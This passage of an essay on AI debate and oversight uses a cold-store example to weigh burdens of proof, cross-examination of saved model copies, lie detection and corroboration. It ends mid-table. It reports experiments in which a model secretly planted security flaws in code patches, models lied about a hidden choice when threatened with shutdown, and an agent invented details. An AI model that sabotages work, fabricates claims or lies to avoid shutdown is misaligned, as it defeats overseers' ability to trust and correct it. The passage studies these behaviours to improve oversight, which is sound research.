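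If the agent reports no warning, the chance of spoilage is only about 1%, and the judge can sell without a test. A judge who tests when the agent reports a warning and sells otherwise loses an average of $2,675 a night if every agent is honest, and $5,000 if every agent always reports a warning. Even the larger loss is a quarter of the loss from always selling.

The test also gives the judge a fairer way to score the agent. Suppose the agent gains a point if it reports a warning and the food is spoilt, and loses a point if the food is sound. An agent that reports a genuine warning gains a third of a point on average, because it is right two thirds of the time. An agent that reports a warning every night is right only 10% of the time and loses 0.8 of a point on average. Honest agents sometimes lose points for warnings they really received, but over many nights they gain more than they lose.

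Judges can often create an option like this. If an agent wants to delete files that it says are corrupt, the judge can have it move them to storage for a month instead. But waiting is useful only if someone will learn something in the meantime, at a low enough cost. If the test cost $25,000, it would be the best choice only for chances between 12.5% and 37.5%. The disputed claim would then matter again, because the judge would sell if it ignored the call, test if it thought one agent in five was dishonest, and destroy if it thought one in ten was.

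Now suppose the laboratory is closed and the lorry has to leave within the hour. With a standard of 1/6, a judge who trusts most agents acts on the call, and training again favours agents that report a warning every night. With a standard of 90%, the judge sells after every genuine warning, at the same cost as giving the call no credit. The presumption only determines which mistake the judge will make, and provides no evidence about whether the manager phoned.

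### When the opponent invents a danger

The second debater may also have a reason to lie, especially when the agent's case is strong. Suppose the judge has checked evidence showing a 50% chance that the food is spoiled. Selling the food would lose $100,000 on average and destroying it would lose $20,000, so the agent should win. The second debater then says that the disposal firm reported a fault in its incinerator, in a phone call that again nobody recorded. The debater says that burning the food tonight would therefore do $1 million of damage.

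If the judge blocks any action that faces an unanswered safety objection, the second debater wins with a lie that took no effort to tell, and half the time the customers receive spoilt food.

Weighing the objection by its probability is better but can still go wrong. The objection changes the decision if the judge thinks it more than 8% likely to be true, since 8% of $1 million in damage is $80,000, the difference between selling and destroying. A liar can lower that threshold to 0.8% by describing an accident that would do $10 million in damage.

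The judge should therefore treat the objection the same way it treats the agent's own phone call. Suppose one incinerator in 1,000 is faulty on a given night, and an honest opponent reports a fault only when there is one. Raising the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 8% takes a likelihood ratio of about 87. If a share *d* of opponents would report a fault even when there is none, the ratio is 1/*d*. So the objection should change the decision only if fewer than about one opponent in 87 would invent a fault.

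This makes it harder to block an action with an invented danger, but an opponent who really heard from the disposal firm will usually lose. Holding the shipment until someone can ring the firm would help an honest debater on either side. But the opponent could also invent a danger from waiting, such as a coolant leak, and at some point the judge has to act despite an objection that nobody has disproved.

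### Who should bear the burden

So far the burden has fallen on whoever proposes the action. Hay and Spier, in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, instead choose the side that can settle the matter more cheaply. In their model, both sides have the same decisive evidence and know what it shows. The side with the burden presents it if it is favourable, and the other side never needs to. The court therefore reaches the right result whoever has the burden, and can choose the arrangement that costs less. It should put the burden on the plaintiff if:

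chance that the plaintiff is right × plaintiff's cost of proof < chance that the defendant is right × defendant's cost of proof

If the temperature log had survived and both debaters had a copy, presenting it would cost the agent $300 and the second debater $100. The agent would need to present it only when the food was spoilt, which is 10% of the time, and the second debater only when it wasn't. The expected cost is therefore $30 if the agent bears the burden and $90 if the second debater does, so the agent should bear it even though its proof costs three times as much.

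Hay and Spier use this reasoning to explain why plaintiffs usually bear the burden. Most people obey the law most of the time, so a court that makes defendants prove their innocence will hear a lot of unnecessary evidence. The same reasoning also explains why defendants sometimes bear the burden. If a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, carelessness is the likely explanation, so the surgeon has to rebut it. A debtor who claims to have paid has to prove it, because producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment took place.

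The burden of proof is also separate from the standard of proof. Suppose both debaters have a reliable video of the cold store, and both know that the second debater will lose if nobody plays it. If the second debater still doesn't play it, that is enough to show that the food is spoilt, even under a 99% standard.

None of this works for the unrecorded call, because neither side can get proof. Whoever has the burden loses, so assigning the burden decides the result instead of making proof easier. Hay and Spier's approach is more useful before the call, because the agent can easily ask the manager for a text message, while the second debater can't record a call it isn't on. That is a reason to tell agents in advance that they will have to prove such calls.

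A different aim can put the burden on a different party. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way of influencing how people behave before any dispute arises. He finds that when the dispute is over one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party affects incentives most. Under this rule, if the question were whether the agent had inspected the store carefully, the second debater would have to prove that the inspection was careless. Hay and Spier's formula could easily put the burden on the agent instead, because the agent knows what it did and may have the records. The second debater can carry the burden only if a careless inspection leaves some trace.

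### How the rule changes what agents attempt

Kaplow objects to standards of proof that consider only how likely it is that the person in court did wrong, mainly because the standard also affects how people act. The prospect of liability deters harmful acts. But people who fear that a court will mistake a harmless act for a harmful one may avoid the harmless act too, an effect lawyers call chilling. For example, doctors may turn away high-risk patients, and firms may compete less aggressively. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it prevents and how much harm or good those acts would have done, which may have little to do with whether guilt is more likely than not.

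The same could happen when a judge reviews actions that an agent has already taken. Suppose the judge condemns the agent whenever it destroys food and can't prove that it was justified. An agent trained on those verdicts learns to sell the food even after a real warning. The judge then rarely sees food destroyed without justification and may conclude that the rule is working, because nobody brings it the shipments that the agent should have destroyed.

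Kaplow also shows that demanding stronger proof of wrongdoing can increase the number of innocent people found liable. Suppose agents destroy 100 spoilt shipments a year, and judges wrongly condemn 10 of those decisions, or 10%. Requiring stronger proof cuts the error rate to 6%, but it also makes agents less afraid to act. They now destroy 200 spoilt shipments a year, and judges wrongly condemn 12 of those decisions. The stricter standard may still be better, because it keeps 100 more spoilt shipments from customers, a benefit that a count of mistaken verdicts leaves out.

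Proposed actions are different because the verdict determines whether the action happens. Kaplow compares them with licences, mergers and drug approvals, for which he recommends weighing how common harmful and harmless proposals are, how strongly the evidence points to one or the other, and what is at stake in each case. In the cold store, these are the starting odds of 1:9, the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and the five-to-one ratio of the losses, so his approach gives the same threshold of 1.8.

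Even for proposed actions, the standard affects what people do beforehand. A company will spend less on developing a drug if it expects the regulator to reject it. Similarly, an agent whose camera can't save pictures may learn to stop inspecting the store, since nothing it finds there can help it win the debate.

### Adjusting caution by results

A judge who does not know how strict to be could start with a guess and adjust it based on what happens. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a five-step method that does this automatically for agents that make many decisions in a row.

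1. The agent puts forward several possible actions, each with a score for usefulness. One of them is a cautious default, the baseline.
2. A group of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also scores every action.
3. The system works out how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline, and adds up the differences. The total is the action's penalty.
4. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − *λ* × penalty. A larger *λ* means a stronger presumption in favour of the baseline.
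5. After seeing whether the action did harm, the system adds *η* × (loss − *α*) to *λ*. Here *α* is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment.

In one experiment, *η* was 0.3 and the loss was 1 for a harmful choice and 0 for a harmless one. With a target of 5%, each harmful choice raised *λ* by 0.285 and each harmless one lowered it by 0.015, so 19 harmless choices cancelled one harmful choice.

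Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed the target by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. If *λ* starts at 0, a *λ* of 3 is always enough to force the baseline, and *η* is 0.3, the excess is at most 11 divided by the number of decisions, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

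The experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, each with a different amount of time. In half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The baseline was the patch written in the least time, which never contained a planted flaw.

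| Target rate of harm | Sabotaged patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept sabotage close to the target, but its caution reduced the number of problems it solved. With a 5% target, it solved about half as many as an agent with no oversight, and only slightly more than it would have by always using the baseline. It adapted well in a test where the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80%. After the jump, it chose sabotaged patches 6.1% of the time, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of overseers with its own adjustable threshold did so 18.2% of the time.

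Caution reduced the agent's reward less in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. With a 15% target, the rate of ethical violations was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the agent earned about the same reward.

The approach is attractive for unverifiable claims because nobody has to decide whether a particular claim is true, but someone has to find out afterwards whether the action did harm. Customers will complain if the cold-store judge sells spoilt food, but the judge may never find out that food it burned was sound. Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in this feedback do little damage over time, but errors that are all in one direction can leave the true rate of harm permanently above the target.

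The guarantee also assumes that the baseline does no harm. The software experiment counted an overlooked bug as no loss, but selling spoilt food loses $200,000. The text adventure had no harmless option either, so the researchers used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that minimum. For the cold-store judge, this method would require knowing whether selling or destroying the food is less harmful tonight, which is what the debaters are arguing about.

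Another drawback of the penalty is that it applies whether an action scores above or below the baseline. Suppose selling the food is the baseline and every overseer thinks destroying it would be much safer. Because they would all score destroying it far above selling it, destroying it would receive a large penalty, and the system would become more likely to sell.

### Rewarding admissions of ignorance

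Under a presumption against the action, a debater with no proof loses whether it bluffs or admits the gap, so it may as well bluff. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding justified admissions of ignorance, which would give the debater a reason to admit the gap. It would have to justify the admission because otherwise it could answer every question with "nobody knows".

Their example is a debate over who will win a long board game, in which the debaters can show the judge only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to tell. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question had an answer. If he does not, Alice's admission was justified. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make debaters admit ignorance neither too often nor too rarely. Designers would notice if debaters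 pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice a debater that failed to admit ignorance when it should have, if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

In the cold store example, the second debater could say that nobody can establish what the manager said. The agent could rebut this claim by naming a check that the judge can make before the deadline. If the agent can't name one, the second debater's admission is justified, and the judge can reward it without concluding that the call never happened.

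But pleading ignorance about an unrecorded call will nearly always succeed. If that plea also decided what happened to the shipment, the second debater would make it every night and the judge would always sell. The judge should therefore score the admission of ignorance separately and decide what to do with the food by weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. The judge could also reward the agent for saying "I can't prove the call, but a $5,000 test would settle the matter", which is true and more useful than describing the call again.

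An AI judge also has to recognise when the evidence is insufficient to establish a fact. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system would undermine fair procedure if it decided a case on such evidence instead of treating the fact as unproven and applying the burden of proof.

Some newer debate procedures can end without an answer. In prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues build on, one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. If small changes in those probabilities would change the conclusion, the procedure returns no answer. This avoids false answers in such cases, but it means the procedure is useful only for questions with stable conclusions.

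The cold store can easily fall outside that group. If half the agents are dishonest, the phone call raises the chance of spoilage to 16.7%, just above the threshold, and the judge should destroy the food, but if 52% are dishonest, the judge should sell it. A procedure that returned no answer would reflect the evidence correctly, but the lorry would still be waiting for a decision, so someone would need to have chosen a default before the debate began.

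## Cross-examining the debater

Discounting and presumptions both apply to the agent's story as given, but the second debater can also cross-examine the agent about it. In cross-examination, one debater questions the other, or a saved earlier copy of it, and can show the judge the answers. For example, the second debater could ask when the manager rang and what the agent did next.

### Questioning a saved copy

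*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people stood in for the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't, and one debater defended a wrong answer. A typical puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes' reading. In the early, free-form debates, even clever judges who spent about an hour were not reliable. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or change what they meant by a word.

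Their remedy works for software but not for people, because it requires copying the debater.

1. Each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims. The system can recreate the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The debaters object to each other's claims, and the next round concentrates on one disputed objection.
3. Instead of making a new argument, a debater may pick any earlier claim, objection or answer and write a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
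4. A copy of the other debater, from the moment it wrote that text, answers in up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since.
5. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's attention. The judge should assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so convincing evidence of a lie settles the whole debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this questioning as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

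Barnes and colleagues also devised a substitute for cross-examination that human debaters could use, though they had not tested it. Each side has two members, one of whom waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story to suit the debate, Bob's partner comes in, reads only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's side, because it suggests that Bob's answer depended on what he heard after that earlier part.

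### Why shifting definitions fail

A debate about prime numbers shows what the copies add. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The dispute soon narrows to the debater's claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend that count, the debater splits the range at 5 and says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10", which leaves three for the lower part.

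If "between" includes 5, the upper part has two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, then 7 is the only prime in the upper part, and the count is wrong. The argument fails under either meaning, but a debater that can choose the meaning later will include 5 when its opponent attacks the count and exclude it when the opponent attacks the addition.

The honest debater therefore asks a copy what "between" means before choosing which part to attack. In the example, the copy answers "greater than 5 and no greater than 10", so the honest debater attacks the count and wins. If the copy had given the other definition, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. If the copies had disagreed, the honest debater could have shown the judge the contradiction.

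The cold-store agent can shift its meaning in a similar way. It says the manager told it that the door had stood open, and it adds that an open door spoils food. "Open" might mean ajar for ten minutes or wide open all night. If the second debater doubts that the manager said anything so alarming, the agent can say it meant "ajar". If the debater doubts that the food would spoil, the agent can say it meant "wide open". A saved copy has to choose one meaning. This should help against exaggeration, which was much more common than outright invention in Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents.

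A copy might also refuse to say whether a claim is true. Barnes and colleagues reply that the debater then shouldn't be able to rely on that claim, since the opponent can show the judge the evasive answer. They do not rule out a dishonest strategy that mixes evasion with inconsistency. They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. This might make training unstable.

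### The complexity result and its assumptions

In Irving and colleagues' original analysis, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP. Roughly, NEXP contains every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer could check, even if those proofs are exponentially long (for example, 2^n lines for a question *n* symbols long).

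No judge could read such a proof. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can describe its stages vaguely and change the details whenever the opponent attacks a stage. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater for a single detail, such as one digit at one step. The copies have no information about which step is in dispute, so their answers work like a written record that the debater can't edit. If the record is consistent, it must contain a false step, and the opponent can lead the judge to it. Otherwise, repeated questions will reveal a contradiction.

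*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a simpler protocol for ordinary computations. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

The NEXP result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, conclude that if the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. Their deliberately simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors were unknown. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater says there are none below a certain size and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Cross-examination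 doesn't help, because neither debater knows where the error is.

The argument for NEXP also relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. The honest debater can then predict how its opponent's copies will answer and pick the question that exposes the lie. In the cold store example, the second debater didn't hear the call, so it can only guess which question might expose a lie.

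### Consistency is weaker than truth

Suppose the agent has made up the phone call and, before saying anything, writes a full account in its private notes: the manager rang at 2.10 a.m., talked for three minutes, and said the door had been open since midnight. Every saved copy of the agent has those notes and gives the same answers, so the second debater can question as many copies as it likes without finding a contradiction.

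In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that questioning saved copies "enforces having a consistent story". Consistency is enough for the judge to find the truth in the prime-number debate, because once the debater has fixed its definition, its claim conflicts with arithmetic the judge can check. But a consistent story about the invented call may not conflict with anything the judge can see.

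Copies of an AI model may agree on an invented story even if the agent planned nothing, whereas two people who make up an alibi tend to differ on the points they forgot to discuss. If the software runs the model without any randomness, ten copies asked the same question in the same words will normally invent the same answer. So the second debater should vary its questions, for instance by asking one copy when the call came and another how long the call came before the lorry was due.

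Barnes and colleagues didn't expect their method to handle claims that rest on observation alone. They had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but their debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation. They decided to avoid questions where a debater can say only "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence". The cold-store agent's account of the call is a claim of this sort, and there is no video to support it.

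*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives a similar limit from a mathematical model of a person who questions an AI system before accepting its claim. In the model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. For example, an organiser can test the claim that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements by picking one at random and checking it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any requirement, the check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a violation. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but don't count as evidence themselves. Under this rule, the agent's answers about the phone call would count only if they led to something the judge could check.

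### How well questioning exposes AI systems that lie

Questioning copies of an AI system can catch it if it lies without a plan. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one object from a list of three to five in a guessing game. After a few questions, they duplicated the conversation and asked each copy about a different object, such as "Is it the apple?" or "Is it the pear?" An honest model would say yes in exactly one copy. If every copy said no, at least one was lying, though no single conversation would have revealed the lie.

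None of the three models ever denied every object when it had no reason to lie. When the instructions said that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.7% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. All three models are now old. The percentages measure how often the copies contradicted themselves, not what share of liars the method catches, because a model that switched to another object on the list and stuck to it would have passed.

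People do much worse when they have to rely on their impressions. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), members of the public questioned two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One agent had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. In 415 completed games, players identified the liar 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on which answers were shorter, more hedged and less helpful was right 75.6% of the time.

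A judge should be wary of that rule. If the verdict is the training reward, dishonest agents will learn to give long, confident and helpful answers. The agents that still hedge will then mostly be honest ones that aren't sure.

### Drawing out details that someone can check

Questions are more useful when they turn an unverifiable claim into smaller claims, some of which the judge can test. The agent can't prove what the manager said, but it can say that the call came at 2.10 a.m. on the office line, that it drove its camera to the door straight afterwards, and that the manager was about to ring a repair firm. The phone system may still list the night's calls, the camera cart may have a movement log, and the repair firm may be able to confirm whether the manager rang.

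If the phone system shows no call at 2.10 a.m., that counts against the agent. If it does show one, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.8 to 7.4, as in the earlier example where half the agents are dishonest.

Liars who add detail to a story make it more convincing but give an investigator more to check. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach, which assumes that many liars respond by offering details nobody can check. A detail counts as checkable if it involves a named person, a camera, or a trace such as a receipt or a record of a phone call.

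Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars. The effect size was 0.42, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.42 standard deviations, a measure of how much people within each group vary. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more such details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time. The number of uncheckable details did not distinguish the groups. So the judge should not find the call any more believable if the cold-store agent adds that the manager sounded tired and that rain was drumming on the roof.

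The gap between truth-tellers and liars is larger when the interviewer asks for details that investigators can check. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) gives an effect size of 0.80 for interviews with this request. Truth-tellers respond by adding checkable details, and liars mostly can't. In *Detecting Malingered COVID-19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026), 410 people wrote to a doctor about having COVID-19, and half of them made it up. A warning about checks raised the average number of checkable details from 4.7 to 11.0 among people who said they had really been ill, but the average stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4 among the fakers.

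The effect may be smaller in practice. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a separate analysis of 28 comparisons, found an effect size of 0.49. The effect was larger for alibis but smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as a debater always does. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, note that at least one of the approach's inventors co-wrote each of 13 earlier reports on it. When they independently repeated an experiment, 34 students stole an exam paper and lied about it, while 38 others went about their business on campus. The effect size was 0.49, compared with 1.14 in the original. Counting all details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with an effect size of 0.80.

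A different technique, the strategic use of evidence, works best when the questioner already has evidence. The interviewer asks open questions first, then reveals the evidence gradually. Someone with something to hide tends to avoid or deny facts that the interviewer can already prove. Across eight studies that Vrij and colleagues cite, the effect size for contradictions between statement and evidence was 1.06.

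Saved copies make it easier to question an AI debater about evidence it hasn't seen. Suppose the second debater has an alarm log showing that the door was shut at midnight. A human suspect who has seen the log can adjust their story. With an AI debater, the questioner can show the log to the judge and then question a copy saved before the log came up, which will answer without knowing about it.

### Whether the psychology carries over to AI

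These studies depend on how people lie. Human liars worry that their stories will be checked, and they keep them simple enough to remember. Other interview techniques make lying harder by adding mental effort, such as asking people to tell the story backwards. None of this necessarily applies to a language model, which can invent a consistent thousand-word story as easily as a hundred-word one.

An agent that invents things without meaning to deceive has no reason to avoid checkable details. The shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's experiment named the colleague it claimed to have spoken to and gave a street address where it claimed to have signed its contract. A judge who counted checkable details would have rated that story highly, but staff exposed it only by checking them.

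Deliberate liars can do the same. Ribatti and colleagues mention earlier research in which people faking symptoms responded to a warning by inventing details that sounded checkable. An AI system trained on a judge's verdicts would soon learn to do this if the judge rewarded such details without checking them. The part of the approach that should carry over to AI is asking for details and then checking them. Even a detailed answer adds little if nobody can check anything before the lorry leaves.

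### What questioning does to the odds

Questioning removes some liars from the pool of agents whose stories survive, but also some honest agents. Suppose half the agents are dishonest, which gives the claim about the call a ratio of 1.8. Questioning then exposes 50% of the liars and wrongly discredits 10% of the honest agents. The ratio for a claim that survives is:

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.655 / 0.2725 = 2.4

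The first product in the top line multiplies the share of honest agents (0.5) by the chance that an honest agent hears a warning when the food is spoilt (0.9) and the chance that it survives questioning (0.9). The second product multiplies the share of liars by their chance of surviving questioning. The bottom line repeats the calculation for sound food.

The effect sizes from psychology give a rough idea of how ambitious the 50% is. If the scores follow bell curves and the judge sets the pass mark so that 10% of honest agents fail, then with an effect size of 0.42, about 19% of liars fail.

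| Effect size | Liars exposed | Likelihood ratio of a surviving claim | Chance of spoilage | Average loss if the judge acts on surviving claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars fully prepared | 0% | 1.7 | 16% | $20,700 |
| 0.42 | 19% | 1.9 | 17% | $19,200 |
| 0.80 | 32% | 2.0 | 19% | $18,200 |
| 1.06 | 41% | 2.2 | 20% | $17,400 |
| 1.28 | 50% | 2.4 | 21% | $16,700 |

Without questioning, the judge would lose an average of $19,900 by acting on every claim, or $20,000 by always selling. Exposing half the liars therefore saves about $3,200 a night, but it requires a larger effect than any of the averages from psychology. The players in Candussio and colleagues' game also exposed far fewer than half the liars. If their questioning discredited 10% of honest agents, their 56.6% accuracy would mean they exposed about 23% of liars, for a ratio of 1.9.

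Questioning makes matters worse when liars have settled every detail in advance, because only honest agents then stumble. Removing them lowers the ratio to 1.7, and the judge should sell. A judge would also be wrong to read a stumble as a sign of lying, since a discredited claim would have the full ratio of 18.

More questions help only if each one has a real chance of exposing a liar. Zhang and colleagues show that every check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose each question exposes 20% of the remaining liars and causes 2% of the remaining honest agents to fail. Five questions raise the ratio to 3.1. The judge's average loss falls until about the twelfth question and then rises. By that point, 22% of honest agents have failed.

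Questioning alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie. An agent that reports a warning every night and survives questioning half the time wins on 50% of nights. An honest agent wins on about 12%, because it rarely has a warning to report. If the judge also deducts one win whenever questioning discredits an agent, the liar's average score falls to zero, while the honest agent's is about 0.11 wins a night. Some honest agents will also lose points this way, so the judge should be sure it isn't punishing forgetfulness.

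### Honest agents that contradict themselves

An honest agent may have lost the information needed to answer the question. A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context, and on a long job the surrounding software may replace older text with a summary. When the second debater asks for the manager's exact words, the context may contain only "manager warned about door". The agent can admit that it no longer has the words, which looks evasive, or make a plausible guess, which another copy may contradict.

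Real uncertainty causes similar trouble. If the agent knows only that the call came some time after two, one copy may say 2.05 and another 2.20. A copy may also predate a correction, as when the agent first said "about two", then checked a clock reading in its notes and said "2.20". A judge who sees only the two times can't tell this from a liar changing its story.

The rule that lets the questioner ask ten times and show the worst answer makes these slips much more dangerous. An honest agent that slips in one answer out of 100 will slip at least once in ten answers about 10% of the time, the rate assumed in the calculation above. If it slips in one answer out of 20, the figure is 40%. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post raised a related danger in the version for human teams, where a debater could ask a question so obscure that two honest people would answer it differently.

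The judge can reduce the damage by looking at all ten answers instead of the one the opponent picked. If nine copies say 2.20 and one says 2.05, that suggests a slip, while ten different times suggest that the agent doesn't know when the call came. The judge should also let the agent explain a contradiction, and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. The judge would have to drop Barnes and colleagues' instruction to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, because under it a debater loses for any slip that looks like a lie.

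Barnes and Christiano found that debaters also need a way to state honest probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose a scoring rule that heavily penalises confidence in something false. The dishonest debater would then gain a little 98 times out of 100, but lose so much the other two times that honesty scores better overall. However, the rule requires a way to establish which answer was right, and nobody will ever be able to establish what the manager said.

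### What the answers disclose

Cross-examination can also reveal more than the judge needs to know. The judge only has to decide what to do with the food, but the answers may show which manager was on duty, that the manager had gone home early, and which customer the shipment belonged to. An honest agent with a duty of confidentiality has to breach it or look evasive. Candussio and colleagues include this problem in one of their scenarios, where the truthful agent has to answer questions without compromising sensitive information.

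A debater may deliberately reveal extra information while saying only true things. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also hints that poor maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the judge forms a belief about something the debate was not meant to decide. The cold-store agent could similarly use its answers to blame the manager.

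Their mathematical analysis uses the protocol described earlier, in which one side, Alice, states a probability in each round and her opponent may challenge it. Because small errors are unavoidable, Alice can shade every probability slightly upwards if some hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Each change is too small to challenge, and she still wins about as often as before. The information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shading, until the transcript reveals the hidden fact. If Alice shades a tenth as much, she needs about a hundred times as many rounds to be sure of disclosing the same amount.

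As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner also challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out while deliberate shading does not, so a run of 100 rounds can expose a bias about a tenth as large as a single round can. If Alice's shading is large enough, her chance of winning falls to at most one in 150. If she is honest and defending a true claim, she still has at least a 60% chance, compared with at least two thirds under the ordinary rules. The judge also has more work. The result covers only this way of leaking information, and the paper has no experiments with real models.

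For the cold store, a simpler precaution is to allow only questions relevant to the food and restrict who can read the transcript afterwards. But if the limits on questions are too strict, they will also rule out some that would have exposed a liar, such as who else was in the building.

### The right to confront witnesses

American criminal law doesn't let a judge's confidence in a statement replace questioning the person who made it. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a man on trial for stabbing another man said he had acted in self-defence. His wife did not testify, because state law generally barred a spouse from doing so without the other's consent. Prosecutors played a recording of her statement to the police, which cast doubt on his account. The Supreme Court held that this violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him.

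Under the previous rule, a court could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. *Crawford* ended this for "testimonial" statements, such as answers to police questioning. Prosecutors can now generally use such a statement as proof of what it asserts only if the witness testifies, or if the witness is unavailable and the accused had an earlier chance to question them. Justice Scalia wrote that the Constitution requires courts to assess reliability "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination".

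The manager's call would probably not count as testimonial, since it was a practical warning to a colleague. The right also protects only people accused of crimes. The reasoning is still relevant to a judge who finds the agent's account plausible and sees no need for questions. But the second debater can question only the agent, which may test whether the agent is reporting the call accurately, not whether the manager saw an open door.

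The right also guarantees only a chance to ask questions, not useful answers. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison counsellor with severe head injuries testified that he had earlier named his attacker but could no longer remember seeing him. The Supreme Court held that the defence had had its opportunity to cross-examine the counsellor. By that standard, an agent that had lost its record of the call could satisfy the rule by answering "I don't remember" to every question, and the judge would learn nothing about the call.

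## Requiring a second source

An agent that can't answer questions about a phone call may still be able to point to someone or something else with evidence of it. The judge can refuse to act on the agent's claim until a second source supports it. That support counts as corroboration if the two sources' errors are independent, meaning that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong. The cold-store agent cites a phone call, thawed frost and a temperature log, but the agent is the judge's only source for all three.

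### Why two claims can be worth no more than one

An agent that would invent the phone call would also invent the thawed frost, so the second claim adds no evidence. If half of all agents are dishonest, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 with or without the claim about the frost.

If one agent reports the call and another reports the frost, and each agent's honesty is independent of the other's, the judge can multiply the two ratios, which gives 1.81 × 1.81, or about 3.3. This raises the chance of spoilage from 10% to 27%, well above the 1/6 needed to justify destroying the food. A judge who destroys it only when both agents report a warning loses $11,870 a night on average, compared with $19,900 for acting on one agent's word. Two matching reports also remain worth acting on until about 71% of agents are dishonest, compared with 50.3% for a single report.

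The second source could be an instrument. Suppose a tamper-proof probe reads warm 90% of the time if the food is spoilt and 5% of the time if it is sound. A warm reading alone raises the chance of spoilage to 67%, which is enough for the judge to destroy the food. Adding the agent's claim raises the chance to 78% but doesn't change the decision.

### What breaks independence

A second agent's report can provide weaker support if both agents share a tendency to lie or rely on the same evidence. How much weaker depends on how honest agents are in general. The table gives the likelihood ratio when both agents report a warning.

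| Honesty of the two agents | Each has its own evidence | Both use the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
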